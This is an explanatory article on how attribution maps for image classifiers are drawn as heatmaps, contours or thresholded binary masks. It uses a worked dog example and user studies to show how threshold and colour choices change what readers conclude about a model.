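# Binary and continuous attribution maps: how thresholds change what an explanation tells its reader

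## How attribution scores become a picture

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Attribution methods partly explain the model's output by giving each part of the input a number, its attribution, for how much that part contributed. The number is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. An attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map, shows all these numbers in the shape of the input. The same method works for text, with one number per word. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model or its training data, and a doctor who reads scans with a model's help may get one alongside the prediction.

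A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million attribution scores, so almost everyone looks at a drawing of them instead of reading the numbers. In a heatmap, colour or brightness varies continuously with the score. A binary mask shows the parts of the picture that score above a chosen value, the threshold, and hides the rest. A contour map draws a few curves, each joining points of equal score, like height lines on a hiking map. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that an explanation can mislead because the attribution method distorts the model or because the drawing distorts the attributions.

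### Where the scores come from

The simplest methods use the gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel as that pixel's attribution. This gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Integrated Gradients accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real image, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*. A pixel's attribution is its real value minus its baseline value, multiplied by the average gradient along that line.

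Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works deeper inside the network, on the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids that record where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps together. In the paper's VGG network, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, or 196 numbers, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. This enlargement creates the smooth slopes seen in a Grad-CAM heatmap.

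Other methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. LIME divides the image into superpixels (small connected groups of similar pixels), perturbs them in many random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. Each superpixel's weight in that model is its attribution. Occlusion covers one patch at a time with a small moving square and records how far the class score falls. These methods need no access to the network's internals, but they are slow, and the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) warns that their results depend heavily on how much of the input the analyst perturbs and in what way.

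### From numbers to colours

Suppose a model has labelled a photograph "dog", and an attribution method has divided it into ten regions of equal size and scored each one. The head gets 0.40, the leash 0.20, the front legs 0.10, the body 0.09 and a patch of grass 0.07. Five background regions get 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The scores add up to 1.

All ten scores in this example are positive, but real maps can also have negative scores, and there are several ways to handle them. Grad-CAM sets them to zero in its last step, on the grounds that they probably belong to other categories in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps located objects less well without that step. In one demonstration in *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) take the absolute value of their gradients, which keeps the size of an influence but loses its direction. Sundararajan and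 colleagues consider it dangerous to ignore the sign, because the maps of two very different networks can then look alike. They draw positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. They advise showing experts both at first and dropping the red if it turns out to be redundant, because negative pixels often sit right next to positive ones along the same edge, where they only add clutter.

The next step, normalising, fits the scores to the range of the screen. The simplest method is linear and sets the highest score to 255, the maximum of an 8-bit colour channel. The dog's head then has a brightness of 255, the leash 128, the front legs 64 and the two faintest regions 6. This preserves the proportions within one picture but not across pictures, because every map now has a region at 255, whether its top score was 0.40 or 0.004. Images that are meant to be compared need a shared scale.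 *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) includes a figure that splits each attribution map into two parts and shows both on the same scale, so that equal colours mean equal values.

With linear scaling, one very high score leaves little brightness for the other pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a photograph of a fireboat. They ranked the pixels by attribution and counted down from the top until they had 75% of the total attribution. The top pixel scored about 25 times as high as the last one counted, so when the top pixel had a brightness of 255, the last had about 10, which the eye cannot tell from black. They fix this by clipping, which sets every score beyond a limit to that limit before assigning colours. Clipping at the 99th percentile cut the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the last pixel's brightness to about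 50, which is visible, but it also made the top 1% of pixels look the same.

Clipping increases coverage here, where coverage is the share of the total attribution that is visible in the picture. For maps with both positive and negative scores, the total is the sum of the scores' absolute values. Real attribution maps tend to have many small scores that together make up much of the total, so a picture can look complete and still have low coverage.

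Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, put these operations into a single formula, a piecewise-linear transfer function. It takes a score t, already scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a position on the colour scale:

- if t ≤ p0, the result is 0;
- if p0 < t ≤ p1, the result is (t − p0) / (p1 − p0);
- if t > p1, the result is 1.

With p0 = 0 and p1 = 1, the heatmap shows every score unchanged. Lowering p1 draws all scores above it at full brightness, and raising p0 draws all scores below it in black. When the dog's scores are divided by their maximum, the head is at 1, the leash at 0.5 and the front legs at 0.25. Setting p1 to 0.5 brings both the head and the leash to full brightness and raises the front legs to 0.5. The background becomes easier to see, but the heatmap no longer shows that the head's score is twice the leash's.

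Published heatmaps can use quite drastic settings. Li and colleagues set p0 at the 80th percentile of the scores and p1 at the 99th, so 80% of the pixels share the bottom colour, 1% share the top colour, and only the remaining 19% show any gradation.

When p0 and p1 are equal, the middle line of the formula no longer applies, every score becomes 0 or 1, and the drawing is a binary mask with its threshold at that shared value. Zhao and colleagues also describe the settings by a centre, (p0 + p1)/2, and a width, p1 − p0. A mask is then a heatmap of width zero, and a steeply clipped heatmap, which has a small width, is nearly a mask.

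At width zero, the drawing no longer shows which of the visible regions scored highest or how far apart their scores are. Regions at 0.40 and 0.07 look the same if both pass the threshold. A mask made from absolute values also shows evidence for the label and evidence against it in the same way. Everything below the threshold disappears, whether it scored just under the threshold or zero. Readers can't tell from the mask how much has disappeared, because the mask doesn't show its coverage, but a caption could state the figure.

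The last choices are the colours and how to show the map with the photograph. Zhao and colleagues use a scale from dark red to bright yellow. Bordt and colleagues use blue, white and red for signed maps, with the extremes clipped. Overlaying the colours on the photograph shows where each score belongs but can hide the detail a reader wants to check. If the two are shown side by side, the photograph stays clear, but the reader has to match locations between them.

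In practice, plotting code combines these steps, as the appendix of Bordt and colleagues' paper shows. For one figure, the code scales the map to run from 0 to 1, averages it over the colour channels and splits it at 75% of its maximum. It blurs the upper part, rescales both parts separately, and mixes them with weights of 80% for the upper part and 20% for the lower. Then it applies the rainbow-like "jet" colours and blends the result half and half with the photograph. The finished picture looks like an ordinary heatmap but contains a threshold. Without the blur, a pixel at 74% of the maximum would land at about 0.2 on the mixed scale, and a pixel at 76% would land at about 0.6.

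### Where to put the cut

Anyone who draws a mask has to choose a threshold, and there are at least seven ways to do so in the literature. They come largely from work on localisation, the task of finding an object in an image using a model trained only to name it.

A common choice of threshold is a fixed fraction of the maximum score. Selvaraju and colleagues keep everything above 15% of the maximum and draw a box around the largest connected piece. *MinMaxCAM* (2021) lists six earlier papers that cut at 20%. *Region-CAM* (2025) uses 35%, and *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images* (2025), a study of radar images, uses 45%. In the radar study, a 30% cut included too much background, and cuts above 45% caught only part of the object. The best of three candidate values also differed from image to image, and the study concludes that any fixed value will serve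 some images badly. *MinMaxCAM* says the same about datasets, network designs and attribution methods. Raising the threshold from 15% to 45% reduces the number of regions shown on the dog from five to two.

A percentile rule fixes the area of the mask, so the score at its edge varies from map to map. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) tries a fixed percentage of the image as one of its three strategies, and Boggust and colleagues test cuts from the top 5% to the top 75%. For LIME, they use a similar rule that fixes the number of units, keeping the five superpixels with the highest positive scores. The weakness of a percentile rule is that a map with one sharp peak and a map that is almost flat produce masks of the same size. The reader of the flat map sees a definite region, even though the scores inside it are barely higher than those outside.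 Boggust and colleagues say that such rules set the number of important features artificially, and they prefer a cut based on the scores, or on the model's behaviour, when the objects in a dataset vary a lot in size.

One threshold used for plain gradients is the mean plus one standard deviation, so the size of the mask varies with the map. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses a simpler threshold, a multiple of the mean, and tries multiples up to ten.

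The midpoint of the range is halfway between the lowest score and the highest. Zhao and colleagues use it because it corresponds to the middle of an ordinary heatmap's colour scale. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) applies it to Grad-CAM maps in the usual form, a cut at 0.5 after normalising. Because the midpoint depends only on the two extreme scores, *Believe The HiPe* (2021) calls it "extremely sensitive to outliers". The paper counts this as an advantage, since its method uses the threshold to choose which parts of an image to examine more finely, and a high threshold saves computation. The same sensitivity is awkward in a picture meant for people, because one outlying pixel can push the midpoint up until nearly everything else disappears.

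Otsu's method, an older technique from image processing, looks for a natural break in the scores. It tries every possible cut and keeps the one that maximises the variance between the two resulting groups. This variance is the share of scores in one group, times the share in the other, times the squared difference between the group means. *SHAMSUL* (2023) uses the method to turn chest X-ray heatmaps into masks. The scores may have no clear break, though. On the dog's scores, a cut below the head gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.40 − 0.067)², or 0.01. A cut below the leash gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.05)², also 0.01. The two cuts tie, so whether the leash appears depends on how the software resolves ties.

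Another rule fixes the coverage, which is the share of the total score that the mask keeps. Fong and Vedaldi call this energy thresholding. It ranks the parts by score and adds them up from the top until the running total reaches a target such as 80%. It is the only one of these rules that guarantees a stated share of the total, but on a map with a long tail it may require a very large mask.

The last way is to pick the threshold that best fits an object mask, which is a human-drawn outline of the object or lesion. Fit is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Suppose the object mask covers the dog's head, front legs and body. A mask of the head alone shares one of these three regions, for an IoU of 0.33. Adding the leash lowers the IoU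 to 0.25, because the masks still share one region but now cover four. Adding the front legs and the body raises it to three out of four, or 0.75. Adding the patch of grass lowers it to 0.60, so the best-fitting threshold shows four regions.

IoU measures agreement with the annotator, not faithfulness, which is the degree to which a map reflects what the model's output depends on. If this model does rely on the leash, a faithful map has to include it, which lowers the IoU. Localisation studies also apply a second threshold to decide what counts as a hit. *Region-CAM* requires an IoU of at least 0.5 between boxes, and the X-ray resolution study accepts 0.1.

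How useful a fitted threshold is depends on which outlines were used to fit it. Fong and Vedaldi choose theirs on a held-out set of images, and *CAM Back Again* (2024) likewise holds that the value should come from data used neither to train the classifier nor for the final prediction. *ACAT* (2023), a study of medical scans, uses the size of the test reference, giving each mask as many pixels as the reference it will be compared with. Nguezet, Fute and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning*, use the full outline. For each brain scan in their test set, they try percentiles from 70 to 97 and keep the one whose mask agrees best with the tumour outline in that same scan, as measured by the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas). The chosen percentiles ranged from 71 to 96, so the masks kept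 between about 29% and 4% of the image. Even with thresholds chosen this way, the best of their three attribution methods reached a mean IoU of only 0.259.

A procedure like that can describe how well a map could have matched a known tumour, but it cannot run on a new patient, whose tumour nobody has outlined yet. Nguezet and colleagues recommend masks made from heatmaps for clinics where outlines are scarce, but their algorithm needs an outline as input. In their system, software lays the mask over a brain atlas, calculates what percentage of the mask falls in each named region, and passes the percentages to language models that write a report in the style of a radiologist. Whether a doctor reads there that a tumour affects a certain part of the cortex therefore depends partly on the percentile used as the threshold.

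### One set of scores, several pictures

The table applies the rules to the dog. The mean of the ten scores is 0.10 and their standard deviation is 0.113.

| Rule | Cut | Regions shown | Coverage | IoU with the outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | 0.205 | 1 | 40% | 0.33 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.213 | 1 | 40% | 0.33 |
| Otsu's method | tie | 1 or 2 | 40% or 60% | 0.33 or 0.25 |
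| Top fifth of the regions | by rank | 2 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 35% of the maximum | 0.14 | 2 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Same area as the outline | by rank | 3 | 70% | 0.50 |
| 20% of the maximum | 0.08 | 4 | 79% | 0.75 |
| Best fit to the outline | between 0.07 and 0.09 | 4 | 79% | 0.75 |
| 15% of the maximum | 0.06 | 5 | 86% | 0.60 |
| 80% coverage | by running total | 5 | 86% | 0.60 |

Some of these results depend on small numerical differences. The leash's score misses the midpoint by 0.005. If the software had normalised by dividing by the maximum without first subtracting the minimum, the leash would have scored exactly 0.5, and whether a cut at 0.5 included it would depend on whether the programmer wrote "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". The 80% rule includes the patch of grass only because the first four regions reach 79%.

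A reader who sees only the head will conclude that the model recognises dogs by their heads, and will probably be satisfied with that explanation. Nothing in the picture indicates that more than half of the attribution lies outside the region shown.

The two-region mask can lead to a different conclusion, because half of what it shows is not the dog. The head and leash look equally important, so a developer might well suspect that the model has learned to spot leashes, and go through the training photographs to check. The suspicion may be right, but the mask exaggerates the leash's importance, since the leash has only half the head's score.

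With five regions, the reader sees most of a dog, a leash and some grass, and naturally concludes that the model uses the whole animal and a little of its surroundings. The leash stands out less than before because it is now one of five regions, and the grass, at 0.07, looks as important as the head, at 0.40. The mask fitted to the annotator's outline leaves out the grass and looks even better. Because the software used that outline to decide where to stop, the mask looks as if the model had traced the dog and erred only at the leash.

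A reader of the plain heatmap sees a bright head, a leash half as bright, and a dim remainder that fades into black. The reader can rank the regions and would probably take the leash for a secondary cue. But clipping the heatmap at half the maximum makes the leash as bright as the head again, and the reader is likely to have the same suspicion.

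## Masks, contours and heatmaps of the same Grad-CAM maps

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment with real readers, unlike the hypothetical ones in the dog example. They drew the same Grad-CAM maps as binary masks, contour maps and heatmaps, and gave each format to a different group of people. They asked everyone for an overlap judgement, meaning whether a map falls on a given object in the photograph.

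The experiment bears on researchers' common practice of turning an attribution map into a mask, computing the mask's IoU with the object mask, and using that number to estimate what people would think of the map. This works only if people would give the same answer whether they saw the map as a mask, a contour or a heatmap.

### Choosing maps that fit badly

The photographs came from a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that includes object masks. Using a ResNet-50 classifier, the researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for each photograph's five highest-scoring labels, plus one for the correct label if the network had got the picture wrong. After they removed near-duplicates, about three maps per photograph remained. Each photograph has only one correct label, so many of these maps explain the score of an incorrect one.

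A map that sits squarely on the object should look right in any drawing, and a map that misses it completely should look wrong in any drawing. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked for cases in between, using three measures from Boggust and colleagues. Each measure compares a binary mask with an object mask:

- ground truth coverage (GTC) is the shared area divided by the area of the object;
- saliency coverage (SC) is the shared area divided by the area of the mask;
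- the third is IoU.

GTC and SC compare areas regardless of how much attribution each part received, so despite their names, neither measures coverage as the previous section uses the term.

The dog's object mask covers three of the ten regions: the head, the front legs and the body. A mask that shows only the head has a GTC of 0.33 and an SC of 1, because it misses most of the dog but includes nothing else. A mask that shows the entire photograph has a GTC of 1 and an SC of 0.3. The two masks have IoUs of 0.33 and 0.30, so IoU barely distinguishes a mask that is far too small from one that is far too large.

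Zhao and colleagues thresholded each map at the midpoint of its range and sorted the results. A map counted as too large if its GTC was at least 0.75 and its SC at most 0.25, and as too small if its GTC was at most 0.25 and its SC at least 0.75. It counted as partly overlapping if both lay between 0.35 and 0.65. They left out too-large and too-small maps with an IoU below 0.05.

How bad were these fits? The definitions imply that

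1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1,

so a map that is too large or too small can have an IoU of at most 0.25, and a partly overlapping map has one between about 0.21 and 0.48. Every map in the experiment would fail the requirement of 0.5 that some localisation studies use.

The sorting also depends on the midpoint. Boggust and colleagues point out that a stricter threshold tends to raise SC and lower GTC, and advise against comparing scores computed with different thresholding rules. Zhao and colleagues accept that the exact values depend on the threshold but expect the coarse grouping to be more stable, which seems reasonable given the gaps between their bands.

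### Nine drawings at a time

The study had 90 participants, 49 from the recruitment platform Prolific and 41 college students. Thirty saw masks, thirty contour maps and thirty heatmaps. Everyone first had to pass a short test with clear-cut maps, then completed 60 trials, 20 for each kind of misfit. The session took about an hour, and each participant received $10.

In each trial, participants saw a photograph with the object outlined and a three-by-three grid of drawings, each next to a copy of the photograph. All nine drawings showed the same attribution map with different settings. Participants selected every drawing that captured the object, or none. The researchers asked them to consider whether the important regions covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it, and included its most characteristic parts. In early trials, the researchers had shown one drawing at a time, but the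 answers varied widely and depended on the order of the drawings.

The researchers made masks at nine thresholds, drawing one at random from each ninth of the range. Each contour map had five curves at evenly spaced levels, from a lowest level up to the maximum. Only the lowest level varied, again with one value from each ninth. Heatmaps have two settings, the scores p0 and p1 at which the colour scale starts and ends. The researchers divided all possible pairs into nine groups of about equal size and took one pair from each.

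The result of each trial was the number of drawings accepted, from zero to nine. With 5,400 trials, the researchers could estimate how this number depended on the display, the fit and the map, while accounting for differences in how lenient people were.

### What people accepted

The type of display had no significant effect on its own, but it did interact with IoU (p = 0.0009). People accepted more drawings as the fit improved, and the increase was steeper for contours and heatmaps than for masks. The table gives each slope as the increase per full unit of IoU. The maps in the study span less than a full unit, so the third column gives the increase for a realistic step.

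| Display | Slope | Extra drawings accepted when IoU rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | Drawings accepted when the map was too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour map | 8.53 | 2.6 | 4.24 |
| Heatmap | 7.96 | 2.4 | 3.90 |
| Binary mask | 4.36 | 1.3 | 2.63 |

The difference between contours and heatmaps was not significant, which agrees with earlier research on binned colour scales. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated their mental effort higher for contours (5.6) than for heatmaps (4.97), but each rating has a margin of about 0.47, so the two ranges overlap.

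On average, people accepted 3.59 of the nine drawings when the map was too large and 2.41 when it was too small. One participant accepted eight contour drawings of a map that spread well beyond a small patch of hay, while another accepted only three drawings of a map that covered too little of a teddy bear. IoU does not distinguish between these errors, but people apparently want the object covered and care less about what else the map includes. They accepted too-large maps most often when the maps were shown as contours or heatmaps. With masks, the acceptance rate for too-large maps was only slightly higher than the rate for too-small maps across all displays.

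Zhao and colleagues also looked at entropy, a measure of how varied the scores in a map are. A low-entropy map has a compact bright area on a dark background and looks much the same at most settings, while a high-entropy map has many intermediate scores and changes with every adjustment. People tended to accept fewer drawings of high-entropy maps, especially when the map was too large, but the overall slope was −0.479 with a margin of 0.801, so it could well be zero. The researchers expected entropy to matter more for some displays than for others but found no sign of that. They also expected complicated outlines to be harder to judge, but people accepted slightly more drawings as the outlines became more complicated.

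### Predicting acceptance from the threshold

To find out which drawings people accepted, and not just how many, Zhao and colleagues fitted a second model, a logistic regression, separately for each display. It predicts whether a person will accept a particular drawing from the map's IoU and entropy, the kind of misfit, and the group the setting came from. Because people judged the nine drawings together, the model also allows answers for neighbouring settings to be related.

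Raising the IoU from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the odds of acceptance by about six for contours and a little over three for masks. Entropy has a clear negative effect here, with coefficients of −2.05 for masks and −1.85 for contours, both with small margins. These estimates are much better evidence on entropy than the uncertain slope in the first analysis.

The threshold people prefer depends on how the map fails to fit the object. For maps that are too small, acceptance peaks at a low threshold, which makes the visible region as large as possible. For maps that are too large, acceptance peaks at a higher threshold, which trims the region back towards the object. For maps that partly overlap the object, the peak falls in between. People also tolerated higher thresholds with contours than with masks.

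For heatmaps, p0 matters most, and raising it also shrinks the visible region. When the colour scale was centred near 0.5, its width made little difference to acceptance.

Zhao and colleagues built a prototype around this model for people who design explanations. The designer moves a slider to change, for example, a mask's threshold, and a bar chart shows how likely people are to accept the drawing at each setting. In one example, a map covers both a microphone and the hand holding it, and the model predicts that people will reject it at every setting. The researchers had not evaluated the prototype, although *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) has since tested sliders with users. The predictions also depend on IoU and the kind of misfit, so the tool needs an object mask to help choose a threshold.

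### Does gradation explain the difference?

Zhao and colleagues think people use the gradation in heatmaps and contours to discount weak regions. A faint patch of background next to a bright object looks unimportant, so they ignore it, but a mask has no gradation to show which regions are weak.

They illustrate this with a photograph of a polar bear. One participant accepted six of its heatmaps, apparently ignoring the dimmer areas around the bear and forgiving a dark strip across its waist. Another accepted only three of the masks, in which the strip cut the bear in two. The averages also fit this explanation, because people shown contours or heatmaps were especially lenient towards maps that were too large, which have the most background to ignore.

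But part of the heatmaps' advantage may come from how the researchers chose the settings. Sampling all pairs of p0 and p1 evenly puts about three quarters of their centres between 0.25 and 0.75, but only half of the mask thresholds fell in that range. People with masks therefore saw more extreme drawings, such as masks showing nearly the whole photograph or only a speck of it, and had more reason to reject them.

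Contours are better evidence, because their settings came from the same nine intervals as the masks. With a lowest level of 0.1, the five curves lie at 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1. Someone who finds the outermost curve too wide can use the next one in, whereas a mask cut at 0.1 has only one edge. This is much like the discounting the authors describe, but with nested lines instead of brightness.

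The finding about width is harder to reconcile with their explanation. A heatmap of width zero is a binary mask, so if people rely on gradation, they should accept fewer drawings as the width shrinks, but they didn't around the centre of the range. However, the nine groups of settings were coarse, and most of the narrowest heatmaps still had some gradation. Comparing full heatmaps directly with masks cut at 0.5 would be more informative and could use the same experimental design.

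### Accepting more is not judging better

The experiment can't show whether heatmaps and contours help people judge maps better than masks do, because its trials had no right answers. By construction, when a map is too large, at least three quarters of the area above the midpoint lies off the object. People with contours accepted 4.24 drawings of such maps, and people with masks accepted 2.63. The contours may have let people see that the highest scores were on the object, and so see the maps more accurately. Or the gradation may have made it easy to excuse maps that broke the second instruction, to keep mostly to the object.

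The number of accepted drawings counts how many settings of one display a person finds acceptable when all nine are in view. But a doctor or developer normally sees a single drawing, with settings that someone else has chosen. A display that people accept at many settings is more likely to remain acceptable when someone chooses its settings carelessly, which is useful only if the map is good.

A more detailed explanation can improve people's understanding while lowering their approval. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts, rather than image maps, that explain biased machine-learning models. Charts that were more explicit about the model's output and about the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered their trust in the model by 0.26. In Zhao and colleagues' study, more detail made people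 more accepting, but the study did not measure their comprehension.

### Overlap and what the model relied on

Even a perfectly accurate judgement of overlap would not show what the network used. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts "grass" for a photograph of a beagle. If the map covers the beagle reasonably well, a person may conclude that the network recognised the dog. Their own stimuli have the same problem, since many of the maps belong to labels other than the correct one. A participant who accepts such a map may be right about the overlap without knowing which label the map explains.

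What counts as a good map also depends on whether the prediction is right. In a rating study with 31 participants, *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2024) defines a good map for a wrong prediction as one that highlights pixels outside the object, and a bad map as one that covers the object. Participants who followed Zhao and colleagues' instructions would have rated both maps the opposite way.

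Boggust and colleagues treat a poor fit as a clue about the model. In one example, a network correctly labels a picture "snowmobile", but the map falls on the rider's helmet. In another, it correctly labels a streetcar, but the map includes the tracks. Both maps suggest that the network might fail on a picture without the usual surroundings.

They also showed a dermatologist a skin-cancer classifier with masks made from LIME scores. The dermatologist was intrigued by masks that included skin around the lesion, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge, and was more concerned about masks that left out part of the lesion. Zhao and colleagues found the same preference, but here there was a medical reason for it. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" only after seeing how many masks fell on surrounding skin or on artefacts in the images.

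This makes discounting faint regions look less harmless. A reader can reasonably ignore a faint region if it is noise, but if it is the streetcar's tracks, the developer needs to notice it, and a mask that shows the tracks at full visibility may help more than a heatmap. The prediction tool carries a similar risk because it will usually favour a high threshold for a map that is too large. A designer who simply picks the most acceptable setting could therefore remove the tracks from view.

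Finding out what a model relies on requires changing the input or the model and measuring the effect. *Saliency-R1* (2026) does this for a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, after training it with a reward based on its attribution maps. The researchers added random noise to either the relevant object or the background. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise was on the object and less when it was on the background, which is evidence that the training made it rely more on the object.

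*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tests a model that answers questions about scanned documents and uses its own heatmap to produce the answer. A separate system estimated which parts of each page were relevant to the question. When the researchers blanked those parts of the heatmap, accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.1%. When they also removed the model's internal representation of the same parts, accuracy fell to 17.5%. Removing everything outside the relevant parts in the same way raised accuracy slightly above the original, to 35.7%. These results show that the model depends on the relevant parts, which no one could have established by looking at the heatmaps.

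Visual inspection is especially unreliable when several methods disagree. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) applied five attribution procedures to a network that classifies grains under a microscope. For the same correct predictions, some maps concentrated on the central grain, while Grad-CAM often produced isolated hotspots elsewhere. The maps that concentrated on the grain did so in the optical view where it stood out most from its surroundings. Someone judging maps by their overlap with the grain would prefer these, but the paper cautions that these patterns don't establish which regions influenced the network.

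An uninformative map can make people worse at predicting what a classifier will do. In experiments with 1,150 participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measured how well people could predict a classifier's decisions after studying examples. One group's examples came with maps of what stands out to the eye, which contain no information about the classifier. That group did less well than people who received no explanation. Maps of what stands out to the eye often fall on the main object, so they could easily pass an overlap judgement.

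Automatic scores do not easily solve the problem. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and Zhang, 2025) compared three attribution methods in a study with 166 participants. Some mathematical metrics were related to how well participants understood the model, but often in a counterintuitive way.

### Later studies

Nobody seems to have directly replicated Zhao and colleagues' experiment, so their results rest on one attribution method, Grad-CAM. Its maps are coarse and smooth, which suits contours. A map of pixel-level gradients would probably produce hundreds of tiny loops, and the good result for contours might disappear. The participants were also mostly laypeople. Zhao and colleagues expect that machine-learning researchers, who know more about how models behave, might judge differently, and they acknowledge that some of the responses were hard to explain.

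The closest later comparison is in *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), which proposes line sketches as an alternative to attribution maps. In its main experiment, 176 people saw pictures of faces for 33 to 167 milliseconds and had to name the expression. Some trials showed a Grad-CAM map on its own, as coloured blobs. Others used the map to mask the photograph, so the important parts of the face remained visible. People did worst with the blobs, even when they had more time, and better with the masked photographs.

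This is consistent with the earlier result. Unlike the blobs, the masked photographs revealed parts of the face, an advantage that Zhang and colleagues call unfair. In Zhao and colleagues' grid, every drawing had the photograph next to it, so nobody had to recognise anything from the map alone.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed ten laypeople about pictures of skin lesions. One participant said that the uneven grey of a masked photograph made the lesion itself seem to vary in colour, which is a warning sign for melanoma. The shading looked like a symptom and did not help anyone to discount a weak region.

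*MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed its 43 participants a heatmap and a masked image side by side and asked them to name the object. Participants later chose the clearest and most accurate explanations, and were explicitly told to avoid highlighted regions so broad that they were uninformative. Such an instruction could weaken or reverse the preference for maps that are too large. Zhao and colleagues' participants also had to check that the regions stayed mostly on the object, but this was one of three criteria.

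It is also unclear how much any of this affects the decisions people make with a model's help. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of user studies with attribution maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results and that features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

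## How people read colours, blur and drawn boundaries

A heatmap doesn't need a threshold, but someone has to choose its colours, and that choice affects which differences between scores a reader notices. Researchers have tested this by drawing the same values in different ways. In two experiments with image classifiers, the drawing style made little difference to how well people judged the model. It made more difference in experiments with maps of terrain and weather, which tested more directly what people see.

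### The same maps in jet colours and as blur

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions. Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one a ResNet-50 network had chosen. The network was right in 50 of the 150 trials, and participants never learned whether their guesses were correct. The final sample was 631 people recruited online, after the researchers excluded 25 who had rushed.

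Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations by estimating how likely they are to lead a learner to the network's answer. Here the explanations were example photographs and attribution maps. The categories had either their real names or the labels "Category A" and "Category B". The examples were helpful, random or absent, and the map was shown in jet colours, shown as blur, or absent. The researchers tested 15 of the 18 combinations, leaving out the three with neither real names nor examples because participants could only have guessed.

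To make a map, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 smooth random masks and averaged them, giving more weight to masks that let the network recognise the category. The jet version overlaid the scores on the photograph as semi-transparent colours, from red for the most important pixels through green to blue. Yang and colleagues saw two problems with this. The colours interfere with those of the photograph, and unimportant regions stay visible and can distract the viewer. Their alternative kept important regions sharp and blurred the rest. It replaced each pixel with the average of a surrounding square whose width, in pixels, depends on the pixel's score z:

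w(z) = 30 / (1 + e^(20z − 10)), rounded up.

Pixels scoring below about 0.33 all get the full 30-pixel blur, and those scoring above about 0.67 all stay sharp. The blur varies only for scores in between, so the blurred version is much closer to a binary mask than the jet version is.

Even so, the two versions had almost the same effect, as both made people more likely to believe that the network had made a mistake. When the network was wrong, either map raised the odds of a correct guess by about 54%. When the network was right, blur lowered those odds by about 39% and jet by about 46%, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

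People who saw real category names but no explanation predicted 85% of the network's correct answers and 33% of its errors. Those who also saw helpful examples and maps predicted 79% and 44%. At those rates, the explanations improve predictions overall only if the network is wrong on more than about 36% of the images. In the experiment, it was wrong on 67%.

The task may also have been too coarse to reveal a difference between jet and blur. The session took about 15 minutes, or six seconds per trial, and participants only had to choose between two categories. A glance at either map could have raised a suspicion. Participants weren't asked which regions they thought the network had used, a question that would be more likely to reveal a difference between the displays.

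### Colour scales and impaired vision

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, compared three colour scales to test CUE, their model of how people perceive, comprehend and interpret an explanation. Two, BWR (blue, white and red) and Coolwarm, are common defaults. The third, Cividis, was designed for people with colour vision deficiencies. Of the 455 participants, 78 reported a visual impairment, including 55 who reported colour blindness.

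Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one attribution method, in all three colour scales. They judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work. Average accuracy was 51.4%, barely better than guessing, although average confidence was 73%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without impairments under any scale.

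People with impairments did report lower confidence, more effort and lower efficiency than people without them. The table gives the size of each gap, where 0 means the two groups gave similar ratings and 1 means everyone without an impairment gave a better rating than everyone with one.

| Colour scale | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
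| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

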